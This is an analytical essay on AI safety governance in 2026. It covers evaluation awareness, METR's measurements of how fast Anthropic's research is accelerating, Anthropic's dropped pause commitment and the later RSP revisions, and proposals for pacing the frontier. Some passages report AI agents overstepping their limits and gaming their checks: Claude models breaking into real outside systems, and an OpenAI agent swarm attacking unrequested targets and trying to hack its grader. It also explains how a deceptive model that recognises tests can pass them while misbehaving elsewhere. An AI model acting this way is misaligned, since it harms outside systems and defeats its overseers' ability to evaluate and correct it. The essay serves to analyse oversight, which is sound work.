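Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means the awareness connects to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

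A rough calculation shows how much depends on which figure applies to the sandbox. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and suppose Mythos 5 recognised tests 35% of the time, as Mythos 5.1 did. Its 39% rate of unsafe acts would then mean it misbehaved in 60% of the scenarios it did not recognise as tests. If recognition rose to 43% and nothing else changed, the rate of unsafe acts would fall only to 34%, so most of the improvement would need another cause, such as better training. If recognition rose to 96%, the rate would fall to 2.4%, close to what Anthropic observed, without any improvement in the model's motives.

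Opus 5.5 is some evidence for the more hopeful reading, because its rate of unsafe acts was almost as low even though its awareness score was barely higher than Mythos 5.1's. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Test recognition could also bias results in either direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model may take risks in an apparent simulation that it would otherwise avoid, so tests that it recognises could make it look worse than it is.

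OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away, so more realistic tests would help. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and it has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

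Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting, but any harm is then real and someone has to find it. Anthropic's first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case. Its second search covered about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

### How far a pass should shift belief

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerously misaligned. A safe system always passes the alignment test, and a dangerous one passes with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system that has passed is dangerous is:

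0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8)

Suppose also that a dangerous system always passes when it recognises the test, and passes one time in ten when it doesn't.

| How often the dangerous system recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2.4% |
| 43% of the time | 49% | 11% |
| 96% of the time | 96% | 19% |

In the last row, people learn almost nothing from the pass. They would need 88 consecutive passes to bring the danger below 1%, and that assumes each test gives the system an independent chance to slip. A system that can reliably spot tests might pass all 88 for that one reason.

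These worst-case assumptions treat every dangerous system as a skilled deceiver. Only dangerous systems fail in this example, so a single failure, however rare, would show that a system is dangerous. Failing a test that models usually recognise can therefore be a good reason to stop, even though passing it is a poor reason to go ahead. Bostrom's model of safety testing leaves this problem out, because the chance of failing a test in that model always equals the system's risk.

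### How fast capabilities are rising

The pace of progress determines how long a safety margin lasts. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's first policy, a sixfold margin lasted eight months. If effective compute grew twice as fast, the margin would last four months. With tests every three months, a model just below the warning level at one test would be about a month from the dangerous level at the next.

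METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the pace of AI progress inside a company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on computing power, staffing and models that Anthropic had not released (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). For their main estimate, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures.

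| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. A new method can more than double the pace of progress even if people invented it without AI assistance. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

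Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Evidence that a company should slow down may also help its rivals go faster, but the public record is weaker without it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz finds METR's estimate unsurprising and the situation grim.

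Other measures are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of research speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an earlier staff survey, asks what questions Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering. Code output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff now produce about eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) gives two explanations that fit this rise. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code was worth little, in which case researchers now spend about a third as much time on code and have moved on to other bottlenecks. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, with each extra piece of code worth more.

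OpenAI publishes many indicators together. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, covers how much its staff use AI agents and what this costs relative to human labour. It also tracks how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, how much code changes, and how OpenAI's models score on its version of Epoch's index. Earlier figures from the company suggested that its agents still needed a good deal of supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that a person had to help in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

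Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses new data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares task horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Index scores converted to METR's measure put the best models' horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. He adds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

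Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while research is messier. METR limits its own finding to well-specified tasks, so AI could be improving twice as fast on those and much more slowly on the rest. However, Naam has little Anthropic data, and responds to critics who suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. The best measure also depends on the danger. Benchmarks may be a fair guide to hacking ability, because a break-in either works or fails, but Naam's in-house figures are probably the better guide to automated research.

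### Two companies, two limits

Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both track the pace of their research but disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in development speed that it can attribute to AI. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the lagging indicator in its Preparedness Framework, is a fivefold speedup over 2024 lasting several months. A company whose research had doubled in speed because of AI would be at Anthropic's limit but well short of OpenAI's.

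Whether Anthropic has reached its own limit is already in dispute. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, unpublished version put the best estimate of the speedup just under twofold and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still judged in late September that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed the line, and Mowshowitz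 objects to its decision not to say so for Mythos 5.2.

METR's figures can support either side. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is below the limit of a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8 times, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above it. Because the limit is well within the margin of error, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic can continue if the rule requires proof of a doubling, but if it had to show that no doubling had occurred, this evidence would not be enough.

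### How high the bar should be

Some advocates of restraint would let development resume only with something close to proof of safety. Their best argument is that people may get no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from accidents how far to trust their tests, but they could not learn from an accident that killed everyone. If models can also tell when they are being tested, a developer might estimate a 1% risk when the real risk is much larger, and a very strict standard leaves a margin for that error.

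Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks AI companies' safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. But he disagrees about how much risk is acceptable, since delay and restraint carry risks too. He thinks the trade-offs could count against the available kinds of restraint even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

He estimates the background risk at 0.1% a year. Suppose safety research lowers the risk from a launch by a tenth each year. Getting from 5% to 1% then takes about 15 years, during which other dangers have a 1.5% chance of destroying civilisation, so waiting removes four percentage points of launch risk and adds 1.5 points of background risk. Getting from 1% to 0.1% takes another 22 years. That removes 0.9 points and adds about 2.2, so insisting on it makes a catastrophe more likely overall. If research halves the risk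 each year, the last stage takes just over three years, and waiting for it is well worthwhile.

The calculation needs an estimate of the remaining risk, and behavioural tests may be unable to supply one. If a dangerous system recognises 96% of the tests, a developer that starts with a 20% estimate learns very little from a pass, so a 1% limit would stop development just as a limit of zero would. A stricter limit does not make the tests more informative. To show that the risk is below the limit, the developer would need evidence that a model cannot produce just by behaving well while people watch. In 2023 Hubinger expected this evidence to come from understanding the model itself. Anthropic's readings of test awareness are a start, but they currently provide a judge's score out of ten, not an estimate of the remaining risk.

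## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It included a promise to pause, which the company withdrew in February 2026. The episode is the clearest test so far of whether one developer can bind itself to stop while its rivals continue.

### The old promise and its exception

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version with the promise, Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That sentence does not mention other companies.

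Under the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI might help prevent. From version 2 onwards, a footnote allowed this if a rival was merely about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, concludes that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

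Anthropic had already changed smaller promises. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to write the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that harm was more likely to come from misuse by many users than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That argument may be right, but both changes came at about the time the old wording would have taken effect.

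By early 2026, Anthropic's models were also getting close to the AI research threshold. Crossing it would have required the "affirmative case" on misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but noted in its update log that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so outsiders saw some of the analysis.

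### When the new policy requires a delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model protect it with security meant to stop states from stealing it, roughly level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND. By itself, Anthropic promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model.

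The new policy relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October, almost three months early.

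Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers "highly capable" models and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic publicly but cannot block a model.

The only required delays are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to highly capable models. In version 3.0, these were models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

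| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
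| A competitor with such a model, or close to one, cannot make that argument | No |
| Its model is below the threshold, even if it could help people make biological weapons | No |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay in the meantime.

In the first row, Anthropic promises to give up a lead by delaying. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would usually limit the delay to a few months. In the second row, Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is. In the third row, where a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has no duty to wait. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

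Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. The decision needs their approval only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

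The two people who would have to order a delay also propose changes to the policy, so they can propose removing the rule that requires the delay. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### Changes since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and two of the revisions affect delays. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to pause in such cases, so the addition states an intention without creating a duty.

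Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for a highly capable model. The threshold is now met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI capabilities are advancing at double the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine).

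Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) made the second test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed without much help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the normal pace, but help from AI brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace progress would otherwise have had, which could have met the test in version 3.1. It does not meet the new test, because progress is no faster than it was before the shortage.

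Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may stay steady instead of accelerating. This is a reasonable way to define runaway progress, but a poor way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, since a chip shortage does not make the model less capable. The change also makes it harder to trigger the only clauses that require a delay. Anthropic's (2026) policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

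### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The models of AI races give Anthropic's argument mixed support. In Gan's model, a single lab substantially reduces the risk by slowing down, but in Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk can rise if the safer country drops out.

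In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also argued that a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. RAND's security level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

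The thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

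These are good reasons to expect that the old promise would have become very hard to keep, but weaker reasons for dropping it, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard. If no company can protect a model from theft by a major power, the old policy implied that nobody should yet train a model that needs such protection, and people who wanted a pause could see that as the policy working as intended.

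### What Williams and Freund think the change did

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would give it a reason to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they would rather have honesty about the constraints than a promise the company would not keep.

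Anthropic reportedly argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because declaring a model highly capable can still force Anthropic to delay if it is ahead.

They consider the losses substantial. A company that had promised to pause would have drawn public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators, if it released a dangerous model anyway. A real pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a Risk Report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would not have the same effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them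 if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead.

However, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and the Risk Reports cover some internal models as well as public ones. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still sets most of the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for releases above a certain capability level, without waiting for rivals. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should do more to campaign for regulation.

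### Whether Anthropic had promised

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the scaling policy, accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company is responsible for this. One critic recalls Anthropic employees comparing the policy, on more than a dozen occasions, to Ulysses having himself bound to the mast. He had many of these conversations because he suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities. Employees disputed that promise but told him to hold the company to its scaling policy.

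This critic makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose account he found consistent. Others point to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, where the general formula for an if-then commitment has no condition about rivals. But the primer also suggests an escape clause if a developer outside the system is close to building more capable models. Karnofsky says he always expected voluntary policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

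He also asks who promised what, and says he has seen few specific examples. Most of the evidence about staff is recollection. However, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models, which supports the critics. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

The two sides also disagree about what a commitment is. An early advocate of scaling policies says the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that changing the text later is a separate matter. The critic replies that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the rule whenever it likes. On this view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky answers that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. Critics had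 expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the central if-then rule, and they say people chose jobs partly because of that rule.

The critics are right about what a public commitment ordinarily means. Karnofsky is also right that Anthropic never gave up its power to revise the policy, as anyone could have seen from the procedure for changing it. Outsiders who relied on the promise were therefore relying on the company's future leaders to still want to keep it.

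### Whether an earlier pause would have helped

Some critics think the larger mistake was putting so much effort into scaling policies after 2023. One estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans built on evaluations and conditional commitments, when people could have asked governments to limit the size of training runs. Others dispute the figure, because much technical safety research continued and few of METR's staff had previously worked full-time on such research.

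Karnofsky says political support for slowing AI fell well short of his hopes, which he counts as even stronger evidence against campaigns for an immediate pause. In 2023 his critic predicted little support, and he thinks there is now about that much or slightly more.

They disagree less about the value of an early pause than it might seem. The same critic doubts that a brief pause in recent years would have achieved much by itself. He would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely, and he thinks the best time to pause would be at roughly the level of capability he expects in early 2027. If he is right, what was lost by not pausing in 2023 was mostly a precedent. That could still matter, since a government or company that has paused once has some evidence that it can do so again.

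### The credibility of the next promise

A promise that a company can rewrite restrains it only while rewriting the promise has more drawbacks than keeping it. The February revision suggests that the drawbacks of rewriting are fairly small. Anthropic had to explain itself and lost the trust of some people in the safety community, but it didn't need permission from anyone outside the company.

A broken promise could also make rivals less willing to slow down. In the earlier two-country example, it could push a rival's confidence below the 57% needed for restraint, even if the country that broke the promise sincerely meant to slow down next time.

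Anthropic could make future promises more credible by making them harder to change, for instance by announcing any weakening months in advance or giving an outside body a veto. Law could help too, but Anthropic covers its legal duties under California's SB 53 in a separate document, so it probably could not be fined for breaking its delay clauses. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return.

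### A delay that no clause required

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting. In the quoted passage, Amodei cites no clause of the scaling policy and says that no incident prompted the delay.

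On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Even if that part was the AI research threshold, whether the policy required a delay would still have depended on what Anthropic knew about its competitors.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to alignment, security and related work. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails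 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

These steps are better evidence of restraint than a new promise would be, because Anthropic has already begun some of them. They are also evidence that a company in a close race can slow down without a rule or an agreement. But a six-week delay leaves little time for safety research. If a launch carried a 50% risk and research reduced it by 10% a year, the delay would lower it to about 49%. Even at Bostrom's fastest rate of 70% a year, the risk would still be about 44%. Anthropic has also published no condition for ending the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resumes because the model is safe enough or because a rival is catching up.

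Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of how much a delay would hurt the company. Any loss of customers would come later, if competitors released better models first.

No one knows, also, whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise if doing so had meant a serious commercial loss. Anthropic said it met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs". When it dropped the promise in February, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but a company can do that without being bound to. Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be hardest.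 A harder test of its voluntary restraint could come in January, if its safeguards are still not ready and a competitor has moved ahead.

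## Pacing by agreement in 2026

A developer that worries about slowing down alone can make a promise that binds only if others join. The promise has to specify who must join, what members must then do, and how they can check on one another. Many treaties similarly take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. Until then nobody gives anything up, so signing is easy, but the agreement may never take effect.

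The chance that an agreement takes effect depends heavily on how many developers must join. Suppose four developers each have an independent 90% chance of joining. If all four are necessary, the agreement has a 66% chance of taking effect. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 95%, but the fourth developer may stay out and continue at full speed.

In the two-country example, going slow makes sense for a country only if it is at least 57% sure its rival will too. A conditional promise can provide that confidence if each side can see what the other is doing. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest American AI companies said that development should slow down, but their statements contained no such promise.

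### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, just after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

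By pacing he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm this. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
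3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people's consent.

The first step would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture by the end of November.

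Evaluators could supply the monitoring that a conditional agreement needs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when a firm cannot hide its progress for long. But the other members also need to see what the evaluators learn. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's autumn assessment of the company's research speed, so a rival checking whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement would have had to rely on what was left.

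Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who sees a company speeding up can report it but has no power to slow it down. That weakness matters a great deal when companies have no agreement to restrain themselves, but it matters less if a report would lead rivals to abandon such an agreement, because the company then has something to lose.

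For the third step, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Counting missiles was much easier than measuring how fast a company's AI improves its successor.

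### Endorsements and commitments

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rival leaders responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

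Of the three responses, only Altman's included a commitment. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and adding that "we will do the same". Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but that decision concerned the company's finances and set no limit on its research. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a general direction. None of the three named a rate of progress, a date or a model that they would hold back.

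US antitrust law may explain some of this caution. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They can both be right, because a company can slow down or admit evaluators on its own, while rivals who privately negotiate a shared speed limit take a much greater legal risk. If a law set the limit, companies would not have to agree on one.

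### How much time the American lead allows

Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the plan's main limit is that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that do not pace themselves will pull ahead.

Suppose both sides have been progressing at the same rate, American developers lead by L months, and they slow to a fraction s of their former pace. Their lead then lasts:

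t = L / (1 − s)

With a six-month lead, developers who go at half speed can continue for a year before China catches up. They make six months of progress in that year, which gives safety researchers six extra months. Stopping completely also gives researchers six extra months, but all at once. The gain always equals the lead, and developers' speed only determines how it is spread out.

Two things could make the gain larger. If American progress is faster than Chinese progress, American developers could slow to the Chinese pace and keep their lead indefinitely. And if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Theft would shrink the gain, because a rival that stole the newest model's weights would immediately erase the lead.

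According to Parekh's summary, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In September he had written that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. So even if American companies spent their whole lead on alignment, they would reach only the low end of that range. The value of a delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. The table shows the risk that remains after each delay, starting from the 50% risk of catastrophe used in the earlier examples.

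| Time gained | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| 12 months | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| 24 months | 41% | 13% | 5% |

Estimates based on computing power suggest that the lead could last longer. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls with helping democracies keep a substantial lead in it. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

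That is a 14-fold gap. Chinese developers would need about 29 months to close it if American developers made no progress, China got no new chips, and better algorithms tripled efficiency each year. They would need about 12 months if they could also expand their computing power fivefold a year, as frontier developers have done. The calculation is rough because it compares single sites, and a developer may be able to combine several or rent chips abroad. But it shows why Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China, since restricting China's chip supply could more than double the time that a slowdown gains.

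Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even that would fall far short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume the work as slowly as they could without losing.

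Lifland's plan gives up part of the lead to send a signal that might fail. Amodei's keeps the lead but leaves the agreement with China until last, although he says the steps need not come strictly in order. Which plan is better depends mostly on the rate in the table. At 70% a year, a 12-month domestic slowdown removes most of the danger, but at 10% it hardly helps, and an agreement with China becomes the main part of the plan. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

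### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their statements were either an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to shape the rules in their own favour.

The charge is plausible in general, but it only partly fits Amodei's proposals. The rules he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small competitors would be exempt, though a company trying to catch up would face the rules once it neared the frontier. The government's plan for reviewing models provides better evidence of an advantage for incumbents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the large companies had read the unpublished rules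 while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

Karpf also distrusts the companies, but because he thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei's worry about AI was not enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In his earlier article, Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning that race. Sacks wanted companies to prove their sincerity before asking for laws, whereas Karpf thinks the conflict of interest is a reason for laws whether or not the companies are sincere.

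Trump also opposed a slowdown. Parekh recounts that Washington called the September statements a hoax, and at the end of the month Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. This opposition is a serious obstacle to the second step, which needs government support. The administration still asked for some oversight, as long as it did not slow companies down.

Others think Amodei should have gone much further alone. In November he recommended a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted for itself, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei will not adopt the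 longer wait without guarantees that competitors will too. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it.

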